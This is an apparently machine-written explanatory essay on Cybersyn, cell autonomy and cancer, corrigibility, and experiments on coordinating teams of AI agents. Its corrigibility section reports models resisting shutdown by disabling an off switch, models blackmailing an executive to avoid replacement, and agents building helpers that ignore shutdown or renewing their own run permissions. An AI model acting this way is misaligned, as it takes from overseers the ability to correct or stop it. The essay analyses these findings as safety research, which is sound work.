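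The waiting time must also differ between indicators. A week may be fine for rising absenteeism but far too long for a fuel shortage about to stop five other plants. The waiting time also can't be shorter than the delay in the network. If figures take three days to reach Santiago and come back as a report, then with a two-day limit the alert would go upward before anyone in Santiago could know that the plant had already fixed the fault.

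The advantage of this rule over the other ways of dividing control is that nobody has to list in advance which decisions belong to the plant. The plant can try anything within its means, and CORFO gives up only the right to interfere early. An overseer of AI agents could use the same rule with a limit of minutes, although the OpenAI agents that organised themselves in July 2026 had no such arrangement for passing problems up to people. But a time limit only works for problems that show up in an indicator and can still be fixed when the time runs out, so it would not help against an agent that deletes the only copy of a database in its first second.

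The rule also had a weak point in Chile. The raw figures went to CORFO before the computer processed them, so the people at the top had the data before the plant received its report and could have telephoned the plant straight away. The plant's time to act therefore depended on people in Santiago choosing to wait, and whoever ran the software could shorten that time.

### What the team built and what it only planned

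Beer promised a system that would begin to help with actual decisions by March 1972. In the four months before that deadline, the team grew from 10 people to 35. To save time and money, Flores and Beer had the consultants Arthur Andersen in London write a temporary version of Cyberstride while Chilean engineers worked on the permanent one. Medina describes how the system's parts reached very different stages.

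| Part | Purpose | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| Cybernet, the telex network | Carry messages between firms and Santiago | In use; the team started from 400 unused machines that the state telecoms company had in storage |
| Cyberstride, temporary version | Test the statistical method | First results in mid-March 1972 |
| Cyberstride, permanent version | Monitor every nationalised firm | In March 1972, still needed a study of each firm to set its indicators and their normal ranges |
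| CHECO, an economic simulator | Try out long-term policies | An early version under way in March 1972 |
| Operations room | Let decision-makers see the state of industry and discuss it | Planned for November 1972; Allende visited a prototype at the end of the year |

The March results only simulated the daily routine that was supposed to follow. MIT STS, summarizing Medina's later book, describes the system as never completely implemented. Espejo recalls reports arriving after a few days, which suggests that at least some firms later received real ones. But a plant's autonomy depended most on a permanent program with indicators and ranges worked out for every firm, and this was among the parts with the most work left to do.

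The operations room, with its futuristic chairs and wall displays, became the project's best-known image. Critics have pointed out that people in the room could see a great deal but had few ways to send out decisions. Espejo concedes that the criticism may have been fair, given how fast the team was working in its last months. In Ashby's terms, the room improved its users' information more than their ability to respond to it.

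### The strike of October 1972

In October 1972, thousands of truck owners stopped work to bring the economy to a halt and prepare the way for a coup. The government used the telex network to keep food, fuel and raw materials moving with the trucks it still had. It extended the network beyond industry, so that messages could travel the 5,000 kilometres from Arica in the north to Punta Arenas in the south.

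CORFO set up a command centre with 20 telex machines. Beer estimated that the network carried 2,000 messages a day. Officials used the messages to track which roads were open and where the trucks were, and to send supplies where they were needed most. Medina concludes that the network helped the government survive the strike.

The network's use during the strike is the best evidence that any part of Cybersyn worked, but it tested only the simplest part, fast communication between the centre and the regions. It didn't test the statistical program. Nor did it test the waiting times, because in an emergency nobody would want a plant to spend five days on a fuel shortage before telling anyone. If anything, the network made it easier to direct operations from Santiago.

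Beer's theory allows for that in an emergency, as his comparison with running for a bus made clear, and the October strike was an emergency. A good test of the design would have been whether the government handed control back to the plants afterwards. But the strike left the government permanently on the defensive, so conditions never returned to normal and the design could not be tested in this way.

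Flores and Beer drew opposite lessons from the strike. Flores still thought the system was useful, but no longer believed it could deal with problems as large as those Chile now faced. Inflation was out of control, foreign lenders had cut off credit, the price of copper was falling and traders were hoarding goods for the black market. His view fits Ashby's law rather well, since a prompt report that foreign credit has dried up is of little use to a government that cannot replace it. Beer, by contrast, drafted a report in December 1972 that proposed extending cybernetic regulation from production to distribution and consumption.

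### Whether the plants gained autonomy

Cybersyn's builders said it decentralised power. In a lecture in February 1973, Beer said he was "making the maximum effort towards the devolution of power". Espejo contrasts the project with the Soviet economy, where managers used coercion to limit variety, and sees Beer's model as a way to balance power between a government and its companies. The design gives these claims some support, because the indicators measured results and left the methods to the plant, and the exception reports were meant to spare the government from looking at everything.

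At the time, by contrast, news of the project in the foreign press fed an existing fear of an all-powerful state. Fifth Estate's *Cybernetic Revolutionaries*, an anarchist review of Medina's book, argues that the project had more in common with Taylorism than with emancipation. Taylorism was the early twentieth-century practice of having engineers measure factory work and prescribe how to do it. The comparison doesn't fit the indices, which prescribed nothing, but it is more apt for the flowcharts, which engineers drew.

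Whoever chooses the indicators and their normal ranges also decides what counts as trouble. Espejo remembers engineers agreeing the indicators with managers and workers, while Medina writes that the government's operations research scientists were responsible for setting them. Both accounts can be true if the scientists consulted the workers and then decided. At the end of 1972, after the strike, Beer insisted that workers should control the use of the system and design the models of their factories, because nobody was "better qualified to model a plant". He probably would not have needed to insist on this if it had been the practice from the start.

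Espejo and his students later developed Cyberstride into a program called Cyberfilter, which a team in Uruguay used to track performance for the president's office. Espejo admired the result but found no sign of Beer's model in it. Nothing in the project dealt with balancing variety between the government and the firms, and he thought it had become an information system for executives. So essentially the same statistical method could serve a president who only wanted to be better informed. The autonomy in Cybersyn had to come from the rules about who saw an alert first and how long they had to respond, which a government could drop while still using the program.

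Medina takes a position between the builders and their critics. She finds in the project's design the same struggle between centralisation and decentralisation that ran through Allende's politics. That seems right, and it makes it hard to tell from the plans whether Cybersyn was centralised. The same design would have let a government leave its plants alone or watch them more closely than ever before, depending on how anxious it was.

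Several years of using Cybersyn might have shown which kind of government Chile had, but the armed forces overthrew Allende on 11 September 1973. He died that day, and the project ended with his government. Fifth Estate remarks that an unfinished project lets its supporters keep their hopes. Critics can keep their fears too, since nobody saw a completed Cybersyn used to order factories about. The economy's performance can't settle the question, because the strike, the loss of foreign credit and the political conflict would obscure any effect of the system on output. Answering it would require only a record of which alerts each plant received, how long it took to deal with them, and how often someone in Santiago stepped in before the plant's time was up.

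## Cells in a body, and whether an AI unit should be able to sustain itself

Chile's factories never worked under Beer's rules for long enough to test them. The human body is an older example of levels within levels, and it usually holds together for decades. Its organs contain tissues, which contain cells, and each of these does a good deal of its own regulating. Beer modelled his five functions on the human nervous system, and the body probably does more than any firm to make his recursion principle seem natural. Biologists have also studied closely what happens when parts of the body stop serving the whole.

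### Regulation that never reaches the brain

When surgeons transplant a heart, they have to cut the nerves that connect it to the brain. The heart keeps beating in the recipient because a patch of cells in its wall sets the rhythm. The brain normally speeds the heart up or slows it down, but it doesn't trigger each beat. The pancreas releases insulin according to the sugar in the blood that passes through it, and individual cells control their own salt levels and repair their own DNA. Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, name circulation, excretion and immunity among the systems that an animal's body coordinates without central control. The cells and organs absorb most of the variety, and the brain deals with the small remainder.

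But a cell's autonomy has limits. In a newt's kidney, a cross-section of a fine tube normally shows eight to ten cells around a central channel. Experimenters produced newts whose cells had extra copies of the genome, which made the cells larger. Fewer cells then formed each tube, but the tube kept its normal structure. When the cells were enormous, a single cell bent around itself and left a channel in the middle. The cells built the same structure in different ways, which is roughly how Beer wanted a firm to deal with its plants.

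However, nothing in the kidney corresponds to the firm's head office. Chemical, electrical and mechanical signals, mostly from other cells, constrain each cell. *Control of genes by self-organizing multicellular interaction networks* (2026) defines self-organisation as a pattern that arises from interactions among components, without a central specification such as a blueprint. It also cautions that whether people think a pattern "emerges" from the parts or is dictated by them usually depends on how well they understand the mechanism. When biologists say that a tissue constrains its cells, they are describing what the cells do to one another. An overseer of AI agents, by contrast, is separate from the agents, so she can fail or be absent while they carry on.

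*Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (2022) proposes that appreciably intelligent things tend to be made of parts that are also intelligent to some degree, with the same loop of perceiving and acting at each scale. This claim about regulation is close to Beer's recursion principle, but Beer also requires each part to be viable, and the example of cells in a body supports that requirement less well.

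### Cells that stop serving the body

Cancer is the body's best-known failure of cohesion. Cells accumulate genetic changes that let them multiply when they shouldn't. In *The Hallmarks of Cancer* (2000), the biologists Douglas Hanahan and Robert Weinberg listed six abilities that most cancers acquire. The cells can grow without the usual signals, ignore signals to stop, avoid programmed death, divide without limit, draw in a blood supply, and invade other tissues. The first three are failures to respond to control from outside the cell.

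Michael Levin, a developmental biologist at Tufts University, interprets this biology more broadly. He describes cells as having goals in the limited sense that a thermostat does, because they act to return some quantity to a preferred value. A single cell's goals cover a few microns and a few minutes. Cells connected by electrical and chemical signals can restore something much larger, as an axolotl's cells do when they regrow a lost limb. Levin uses the term "cognitive light cone" for the size of the largest goal a system can pursue.

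Moreddu and Levin (2025), in *Cancermorphic Computing Toward Multilevel Machine Intelligence*, apply this idea to cancer. On their account, a cell becomes cancerous by disconnecting from the signalling network that holds the pattern of the organ. Its goals shrink to those of its single-celled ancestors, and the rest of the body becomes an environment for it to exploit. They call cancer a "dissociative identity disorder" of the cells' collective intelligence.

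Biologists agree that cells in a tissue exchange signals, and that cancer cells often lose the specialised character of the tissue they came from. The claims that the cells had shared goals and that a tissue has an identity to lose are Levin's interpretation. Most cancer researchers treat genetic damage as the main cause of cancer and poor communication between cells as an effect of that damage, whereas Levin treats the disconnection as fundamental. Both views predict that cancer cells serve themselves, so observing that they do is not enough to test Levin's account.

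Overseers can learn something from cancer without accepting Levin's interpretation, because a healthy body gives its cells a great deal of autonomy over how they work but very little control over whether they survive. In an adult, tens of billions of cells kill themselves every day. The biologist Martin Raff argued in 1992 that most animal cells do this unless they constantly receive survival signals from other cells. A cell that drifts away from its tissue therefore usually dies, and cancer spreads only when that safeguard fails.

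### Bennett's case for delegating control

Michael Timothy Bennett, a computer scientist at the Australian National University, thinks AI designers could learn from how much the body leaves to its cells. In *Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?* (2024), he argues that biological systems are more intelligent than the kinds of AI that dominate today, but allows that future systems could be different. He measures intelligence by how few examples and how little energy a system needs to adapt, so a system can perform better than an animal and still count as less intelligent.

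Bennett treats any system as a stack of layers. In a computer, a model runs on software libraries, which run on a chip. Engineers usually fix the lower layers, so only the top of the stack adapts once the system is in use. In an organism, cells, organs and the whole animal all adapt. He calls the level at which adaptive control sits "delegation", which he distinguishes from distributing work. A job may run on a thousand chips without any of them controlling anything, and a chip removed from the system doesn't continue the job by itself.

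Bennett's formal argument rests on weakness, a measure of how much a policy leaves open. Suppose a coding agent can commit itself to any combination of three things: running the tests, writing documentation and using the company's own library. A policy that requires only the tests allows four sets of commitments: the tests alone, the tests with either of the other two, and all three. Its weakness is therefore 4. A policy that requires two of the commitments has a weakness of 2, and one that requires all three has a weakness of 1. A weak policy in this sense is a permissive one, which may work well or badly.

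His main theorem, the Law of the Stack, limits what one layer can do by what the layer below leaves open:

W(upper) ≤ 2^W(lower)

Here W(lower) is the weakness of the policy in force at one layer, and W(upper) is the weakness of the most permissive correct policy at the layer above. Bennett states an equivalent result in terms of "utility", which is W(upper) minus the number of correct outputs. The result holds because each possibility that the lower policy leaves open supplies at most one item of vocabulary to the layer above, and n items can form at most 2^n combinations. In the example, the upper layer has at most 2 possible statements if the lower policy fixes all three commitments, and up to 16 if it fixes only the tests.

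Like Ashby's law, the theorem is safe because it is about counting, but both give only a ceiling, without showing how close any real system comes to it. The ceiling also rises very fast. A lower policy with a weakness of 20 already allows the upper layer more than a million possibilities, so the ceiling matters mostly when the lower layer has almost no freedom. The theorem therefore supports leaving the lower layer some slack, but it can't show that organisms adapt better than AI because they delegate more.

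Bennett's experiments tested a related point. A system that preferred weak policies generalised 110 to 500 per cent better than one that preferred simple ones. The task was binary arithmetic, according to his later survey, *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025). The results are evidence for a way of choosing between hypotheses, but the tests did not compare cells with chips.

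Bennett advises designers to impose the weakest constraints that still produce the behaviour they need, which is close to Beer's maxim about restricting the parts only as far as the whole requires. He cites both Ashby and Beer, and interprets delegation as a way to produce requisite variety by spreading adaptation across the layers. He also warns about the effects of overly tight constraints.

Suppose three agents must all exchange data in the same format. The first can handle CSV, JSON and XML, the second JSON and XML, and the third JSON and YAML, so JSON is the only format all three share. An overseer then forbids the second agent to use JSON, perhaps for a good security reason. No format now works for all three, but the first and second can still exchange XML, and the first and third can still exchange JSON. Bennett calls such a subgroup a splinter. He proves that when no policy satisfies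 every part of a system, anything the system continues to do must leave out at least one part.

Bennett calls this state "cancer-like", but says he means it as an analogy and makes no biological claim. The caution is needed because the proof shows only that the parts can't all cooperate. They might do harm, but they might also stop and report the problem. In Bennett's account, splinters form because control from above is too tight for the circumstances, while in Levin's, cancer cells leave because they have lost contact with their neighbours. An overseer may well need both to loosen her rules, as Bennett's diagnosis implies, and to check that her agents are still receiving one another's messages, as Levin's implies.

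### Why machines don't get cancer

Pezzulo and Levin say that "for now, robot cancer is not an issue", because engineers build most machines in layers with error correction between them. The parts that carry out a high-level task therefore have very little autonomy, though they add that this could change. Moreddu and Levin similarly say that the parts of robots and computers have no significant agendas to pursue. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) says that today's "single-level engineered devices" are not yet susceptible to cancer.

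This mostly fits with Bennett's expectation that parts with more freedom have less reason to splinter, if we separate what parts are able to do from what they are allowed to do. Bennett's cancer-like state requires parts that can still act independently, as cells and people can. A chip can't, so constraining it too tightly can't make it defect. The risk comes from combining parts that can act alone with constraints that they can't all satisfy.

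The reassurance about machines therefore applies much less to AI agents than to chips. An agent that chooses its own steps, runs commands and sends messages can do a great deal, whatever its instructions permit. The OpenAI agents that organised themselves in July 2026 suggest that "for now" may already have ended for groups of agents. An overseer could go back to parts that can't defect by replacing her agents with fixed scripts, but she would have to absorb all the variety the scripts couldn't handle.

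Moreddu and Levin regard the machines' immunity as a limitation, because they think the same autonomy that makes cancer possible also makes living things adaptable. They may be right about biology, but an engineer can still decide that an unadaptable machine is better for a particular job, an option that was rarely available in the evolution of cells.

### Viability and corrigibility

Taken literally, Beer's recursion theorem requires the body's parts to be capable of independent existence, and few human cells are. Most normal human cells stop dividing after some dozens of divisions in a laboratory dish. The human cells that have come closest to independent existence are cancer cells, since the ones that laboratories have kept growing the longest came from a tumour that doctors removed from Henrietta Lacks in 1951. Mitochondria, which supply a cell's energy, descend from free-living bacteria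 but can no longer live outside a cell. The body is full of nested regulation and is the example that makes the theorem most attractive, but it does not satisfy the theorem taken literally.

A looser reading works better, in which a part could count as viable if it can run itself for as long as the whole provides suitable conditions. Beer may have meant something like this, since a paper plant without suppliers or customers wouldn't last long either. This reading separates two abilities that the word "viable" combines. A unit regulates a task when it deals with whatever threatens the work, and it sustains itself when it deals with whatever threatens its own existence. A liver cell regulates its task very well but can sustain itself only while the body supports it.

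In AI safety, the second ability conflicts with corrigibility, which Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong introduced in *Corrigibility* (2015). They call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, even though most goals give it an incentive to resist. Such a system tolerates or helps with attempts to change it or switch it off. It doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers, and it repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them. When it builds new systems, it must also preserve people's ability to correct it, so it can't create subagents that resist shutdown.

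An agent can have an incentive to resist being switched off without fearing death. Suppose an agent always chooses the action with the highest expected score. It scores 10 for finishing its task and 0 if someone stops it first, with no points for its own survival. There is a 30 per cent chance that someone will stop it. If it leaves the off switch alone, its expected score is 0.7 × 10 = 7. If it loses 1 point for the effort of disabling the switch, its expected score is 10 − 1 = 9, so it disables the switch.

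Soares and colleagues examined a remedy called utility indifference, which adjusts the score so that the agent loses nothing by being stopped. In the example, the agent would receive 10 points for shutting down when told to. It would leave the switch alone, because it expects 10 points if it does and 9 if it disables the switch. But an agent that is indifferent to the switch also has no reason to keep it working. If the agent builds a helper, and making the helper obey the switch would lose it 0.1 points, it will build one that doesn't obey. The researchers found no proposal that met all their requirements. The problem with helpers matters a great deal in stacked oversight, where most of the agents may be helpers that another agent created.

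However, Pezzulo and Levin write that an organism's most basic goals need protection from outside influence, so that evidence and events don't easily change them. They call the result a rudimentary self that is "stubbornly maintained". This stubbornness keeps an organism alive in changing surroundings, but it also makes an AI system hard to correct. An overseer who made every AI unit viable in Beer's literal sense would be building in the resistance that Soares and colleagues wanted to keep out.

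Whether problem-solving ability can be separated from resistance to containment is still an open question. Giuffrida (2026) argues in a master's thesis at York University in Toronto that solving problems requires autonomy and that autonomous agents inherently resist containment. If so, no unit could be both good at its task and easy to stop. Programmed cell death is a counterexample, because cells solve difficult problems and still die when the body signals them to. That arrangement took a very long time to evolve, though, and it sometimes fails.

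### What a long task requires

There is a good case for letting AI units regulate their task while leaving their survival to others. Hossaini, in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, argues that the nearer danger from AI is biological-style agency, which doesn't depend on high intelligence. Organisms use energy from their surroundings to maintain and reproduce themselves, while current AI systems pursue goals that somebody else assigned. On this view, giving a unit the means to maintain itself would remove one of the main differences that keep it manageable. Software also needs self-preservation less than a cell does, because an overseer can start a new copy of an agent from saved files, whereas nobody can restore a dead cell.

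The case for letting an AI unit sustain itself becomes stronger as tasks get longer. An agent that works for ten minutes can simply fail if its machine crashes. An agent that works for three weeks has to survive crashes, obtain more computing time, remember what it was doing, and keep to its goal when a web page or another agent tells it to do something else. Pezzulo and Levin note that developers already regard keeping coherent goals over long periods as important for AI agents. They go further, calling autonomy, including goals that a system maintains for itself, "fundamental, not optional", and they doubt that designers can easily add it later. But they accept that artificial systems, unlike organisms, don't necessarily need to sustain themselves before they can do anything else.

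Most of what a long task needs can be provided without making the unit harder to stop. The following examples are illustrations.

| What the task needs | An arrangement the overseer can end | An arrangement she may be unable to end |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery from a crash | A separate program restarts the agent from saved notes, unless she has cancelled the job | The agent keeps running copies of itself on other machines |
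| More computing time | The agent asks for it and gives a reason | The agent opens and pays for its own accounts |
| Protection from false instructions | The agent checks that an order to stop comes from her | The agent treats every order to stop as an attack |
| Helpers | They stop when she stops the agent | They carry on without it |

The third row is the hardest to get right. An agent that anyone can stop is easy to sabotage, so it must resist some people and obey others, and it may misjudge whom to obey.

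Experiments in 2025 showed that some models would interfere with an off switch to finish quite trivial work. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade Research describe one such experiment in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*. They gave models a series of simple maths problems and warned them partway through that the machine would shut down if they asked for the next one. Some models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes disabled the shutdown program, even when their instructions said not to interfere with it. The rate depended heavily on the wording of the instructions and reached 97 per cent in some versions of the test.

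Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, examined the same behaviour in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They found that Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped resisting once the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over the task. They concluded that the model had resisted because the instructions were unclear about which mattered more, and that there was no need to assume a drive to survive. That explanation fits the off-switch arithmetic, in which the task alone gives a unit reason to resist shutdown. It is only partly reassuring, because an overseer can't foresee every conflict between a task and a shutdown and settle it in advance.

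Other results are harder to explain as confusion over instructions. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues placed models in a fictional company that planned to replace them. Some models blackmailed an executive over his affair, and some did so even when they faced only replacement, with no conflict over goals. The researchers designed the scenario to leave few other options, so it shows what the models could do but gives little idea of how often they would do it in real use. Developers have since replaced most of the models tested, and newer ones may behave better or worse.

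Cells depend on survival signals, which suggests a safeguard that doesn't require an agent to cooperate when it is shut down. An agent's permission to run could expire every hour unless someone renews it. An agent that lost contact with its overseer would then stop instead of carrying on unsupervised. But renewals take up the overseer's time. Fifty agents would need 400 renewals over an eight-hour day, and at a minute each these would fill 400 of her 480 minutes. She would almost certainly hand the job to a program or an AI overseer, and the safeguard would then be only as reliable as that program or overseer. It would also fail if an agent learned to renew its own permission, much as some cancer cells produce their own growth signals.

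## An experiment on how tightly to coordinate AI agents

Researchers can give the same tasks to the same AI models repeatedly and change only how the agents work together, a kind of controlled comparison that nobody could make between tight and loose control of Chile's industry from Santiago. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares five arrangements of agents in this way, and its results are probably the most direct measurement of how much coordination helps and harms AI teams.

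Researchers from Google and MIT published the first version of the paper in December 2025 and a revised one in April 2026. The revision covers 260 configurations, up from 180. A configuration is one model, or family of model settings, working in one arrangement on one benchmark (a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule).

### Five arrangements and six benchmarks

| Arrangement | Who works on the task | How the agents influence one another |
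|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent | No other agents |
| Independent | Three agents | No contact; a final step merges their outputs |
| Centralised | Three agents and an orchestrator | Only through the orchestrator, which divides the work and reviews it |
| Decentralised | Three agents | Everyone debates with everyone for up to three rounds |
| Hybrid | Three agents and an orchestrator | Through the orchestrator, with some direct contact as well |

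The orchestrator is another AI agent, so no arrangement includes a human overseer. In Beer's terms, the orchestrator does the work of System Three, dividing resources and checking results. The debates are closer to the mutual adjustment that Espejo and Gill recommended. Agents in the independent arrangement have the most autonomy, since the others cannot affect them.

The first version used four benchmarks. Finance-Agent has 50 questions of the kind a junior analyst might get, and BrowseComp-Plus has 100 questions whose answers are spread over several web pages. PlanCraft has crafting problems from Minecraft, and Workbench has office tasks such as managing email and calendars. The revision added 20 tasks each from SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix bugs in real software, and Terminal-Bench, where they work from a command line. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the strongest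 in the original set included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All arrangements used the same tools and task instructions.

### Where teams helped and where they did harm

The next table gives the average success rate of single agents on the first four benchmarks and how much better or worse the teams did in relative terms.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
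|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Web navigation | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Office jobs | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.7% |
| Sequential planning | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.4% | −41.4% |

These gains are relative, so they can mislead. The 80.8 per cent gain on financial analysis was a large rise in the success rate, from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent. The 9.2 per cent gain on web navigation was a rise from 31.8 to 34.7 per cent, or about three more questions in a hundred.

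Financial questions suit a team because they divide easily into parts that agents can work on independently. One agent can study a company's revenue while another studies its costs and a third compares it with competitors. Much of the gain came without any coordination. Independent teams reached about 55 per cent, and adding an orchestrator raised that by about eight points.

In the planning benchmark, each action changes what the next one has to work with. If one agent turns the last logs into planks, another agent that doesn't know this will plan to use logs that are gone. Every kind of team did worse than a single agent doing all the work, by between 39 per cent (hybrid) and 70 per cent (independent). The drop was smaller for teams whose members communicated than for those whose members didn't, which fits the direction of Beer's first axiom.

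*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) gives a small example of how dividing such work uses more tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write. Repairing a software fault takes three steps: interpreting the failed test, finding the cause and writing the repair. If each step takes 100 tokens, a single agent needs 300. If three agents take a step each, there are two handovers, and each handover uses 25 tokens to send a message and 20 for the recipient to work out what the message left out. The team therefore needs 390 tokens. That is 30 per cent more for the same repair, unless one of the three knows something that a single agent wouldn't.

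Kim and colleagues attributed the difference between finance and planning to whether later steps depend on earlier ones. Difficulty is an unlikely explanation, since they gave the two benchmarks nearly the same complexity score, 0.41 and 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. An overseer can often judge how dependent the steps are before she starts, by asking whether each unit could finish its part without hearing from the others.

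### The 45 per cent threshold

Kim and colleagues also propose that once a single agent working alone succeeds on more than about 45 per cent of a set of tasks, adding agents brings diminishing or negative returns. They reason that a good agent leaves less for the others to improve, while coordinating them takes just as much work.

The averages in the table are mostly consistent with this. Teams gained most on financial analysis, where single agents were below the threshold, and gained little or lost on the two benchmarks where single agents were above it. But being below the threshold doesn't guarantee a gain, as the independent teams' results on web navigation show.

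The researchers call this their most robust finding, which seems too generous. They tested it with a regression, a statistical model that estimates how much each factor contributes to success. One term in the model is the single agent's score, and another combines that score with the size of the team. The first term passes their strictest tests, but it mostly reflects that some tasks are easier than others. The claim about adding agents depends on the combined term, which is no longer statistically significant once they account for having only six benchmarks (p = 0.105).

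The two added benchmarks offer some separate support. The rule held in 15 of 16 pairings of a model with a benchmark. But each success rate is based on only 20 tasks, so its margin of error is about plus or minus 20 points. GPT-5 solved 30 per cent of the Terminal-Bench tasks alone and 50 per cent in a hybrid team, and the plausible ranges for the two figures overlap widely. Chance alone can also produce the pattern, because a team can more easily beat a single agent whose score was lowered by bad luck than one whose score was raised by good luck.

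Even so, the rule suggests an easy precaution, which is to try one agent on a sample of the work before building a team. If that agent already does well, the overseer should have a specific reason for adding more.

### The cost of coordination

Agents that coordinate spend some of their effort dealing with one another. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average to finish a task, where a turn is one round of reasoning and responding. Independent teams took 11.4, decentralised teams 26.1, centralised teams 27.7 and hybrid teams 44.3. Kim and colleagues call the extra turns overhead, which was 285 per cent of the single agent's turns for a centralised team and 515 per cent for a hybrid one.

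The researchers aimed to give every arrangement the same total number of reasoning tokens, averaging 4,800 per attempt. With that total, a single agent has about 670 tokens for each turn, a centralised team about 170 and a hybrid team about 110. This is a version of Espejo's control dilemma, because the tokens agents use for reporting and discussion are not available for the task.

The overhead also grows faster than the team. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve in which the number of turns roughly triples when the team doubles. It predicts about 157 turns for ten agents, more than twenty times what a single agent needs. They fitted the curve to averages for very small teams, so the figure for ten is a guess. They also argue that each agent has too little capacity left for reasoning once a team exceeds three or four. However, in a separate test with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best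 in teams of seven.

The budgets were probably not equal. The settings allowed a single agent 10 steps per task, while the three workers in a centralised team could take 45 in total (three steps each in up to five rounds). Kim and colleagues also report that single agents had about three times as much success per token as centralised teams. Single agents and centralised teams succeeded almost equally often across the first four benchmarks, at 46.6 and 46.3 per cent respectively, which implies that the teams used about three times as many tokens.

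If the teams did have larger budgets than the single agent, their losses on planning are more convincing, because they did worse even with the extra resources. Their gains on financial analysis are less convincing, because a single agent with three times the budget might have closed part of the gap.

A related experiment gives some reason to suspect this. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared single agents with five team designs, including debates and chains of workers, giving each design the same total number of tokens for thinking. The questions required several facts in sequence, such as finding the birthplace of a certain film's director. The single agent came first, or was statistically tied for first, at every budget except the smallest, which was too small for useful reasoning.

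Tran and Kiela base their explanation on the data processing inequality, a theorem which implies that a message one agent writes for another can't contain more information about the right answer than the material the agent wrote it from. An ideal single agent that sees all the material can therefore do at least as well as any team that passes summaries. Real models, however, overlook things in long or cluttered material. Tran and Kiela expect teams to catch up when this happens, or when the teams spend more computation.

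Tran and Kiela also found that equal budgets are hard to enforce. When Gemini 2.5 models worked alone, their visible reasoning stopped well short of the budget. A team with the same budget called the model several times and produced more reasoning in total, which gave it an advantage despite the nominally equal budgets. Kim and colleagues also used Gemini 2.5 models, but Tran and Kiela's tasks involved only answering questions, without changing files or using tools. Their experiment is therefore not a replication of Kim and colleagues' and can't show how a fair budget would have affected the finance results.

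### What the figures 17.2 and 4.4 measure

Kim and colleagues score each arrangement for "error amplification", with a single agent set at 1. Independent teams score 17.2, decentralised teams 7.8, hybrid teams 5.1 and centralised teams 4.4. A reader could easily take the first score to mean that independent teams fail 17 times as often as a single agent.

That is impossible, because single agents failed 53.4 per cent of the tasks on the first four benchmarks, and 17 times that rate would exceed 100 per cent. Independent teams failed 63 per cent, or 1.2 times as many. Centralised teams failed 53.7 per cent, almost the same as single agents.

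The first version of the study encouraged the misreading by defining error amplification as a ratio of failure probabilities. In the revision, Kim and colleagues distinguish task-level errors from errors in the trace, the record of what the agents wrote and did. The figures 17.2 and 4.4 come from an analysis of tokens in the traces, so they describe mistakes made during the work, some of which never reach the final answer. The researchers also applied one figure per arrangement to every benchmark, so the figures can't show whether errors spread more in planning than in finance.

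Kim and colleagues also compared rates of factual error in the same study and found much smaller differences. Teams with some form of checking made 22.7 per cent fewer errors than single agents on average, and independent teams made 4.6 per cent more. Independent teams came last on both measures, but centralised teams did better than a single agent on one and worse on the other. The order of the arrangements is safer to rely on than the size of the gaps.

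The types of error help explain the ranking. In roughly 16 to 25 per cent of cases, single agents left out relevant information they had already found. An orchestrator reduced this to 8.3 per cent, while the rate for independent teams was 24.1 per cent. Checking also introduced errors, such as two agents misunderstanding a message or taking the same job. The rate of these errors was 1.8 per cent in centralised teams but 12.4 per cent in hybrid teams, where agents received instructions from both the orchestrator and their colleagues.

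### How much a reviewer can catch

Banu offers a simple model of why a central reviewer helps. Each of n agents does a separate part of a job and gets it wrong with probability p. The whole job fails if a single error survives. Without a reviewer, the probability of failure is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A reviewer, or hub, who catches a share d of the errors reduces each agent's chance of spoiling the job from p to p(1 − d), so the probability of failure becomes

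1 − (1 − p(1 − d))^n

In Banu's example, three agents are each wrong 10 per cent of the time. Their job fails 27 per cent of the time without a reviewer, and 14 per cent if a reviewer catches half the errors. Now suppose a larger team has ten agents, each wrong 5 per cent of the time. The chance that all ten are right is 0.95 to the tenth power, or 0.60, so the job fails 40 per cent of the time. If a hub catches three in four errors, each agent's chance of making an uncaught error falls to 1.25 per cent, and the job fails about 12 per cent of the time.

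| Share of errors the hub catches | How often the ten-agent job fails |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| Half | 22% |
| Three in four | 12% |
| Nine in ten | 5% |

The hub has to catch nine errors in ten before the whole job is as reliable as one agent's part of it. But a single agent that did all ten parts, with the same 5 per cent chance of error on each, would also fail 40 per cent of the time. The "amplification" comes from comparing a large job with a small one, rather than from using a team.

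Banu warns against using this model to explain the trace figures, even though 17.2 divided by 4.4 is 3.9, about the improvement to expect from a hub that catches three errors in four when errors are rare. In the model, a team of three can amplify errors at most threefold, so a figure of 17.2 must be measuring something else. The only result common to the model and the experiment is that review reduces the spread of errors.

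In the model, the agents' errors are independent, but this is often false for AI agents. Ten copies of one AI model may misread an instruction in the same way. In the extreme case, where all ten go wrong on the same 5 per cent of jobs, an unreviewed team fails 5 per cent of the time instead of 40. But a hub running on the same AI model may share the workers' faults and miss those errors.

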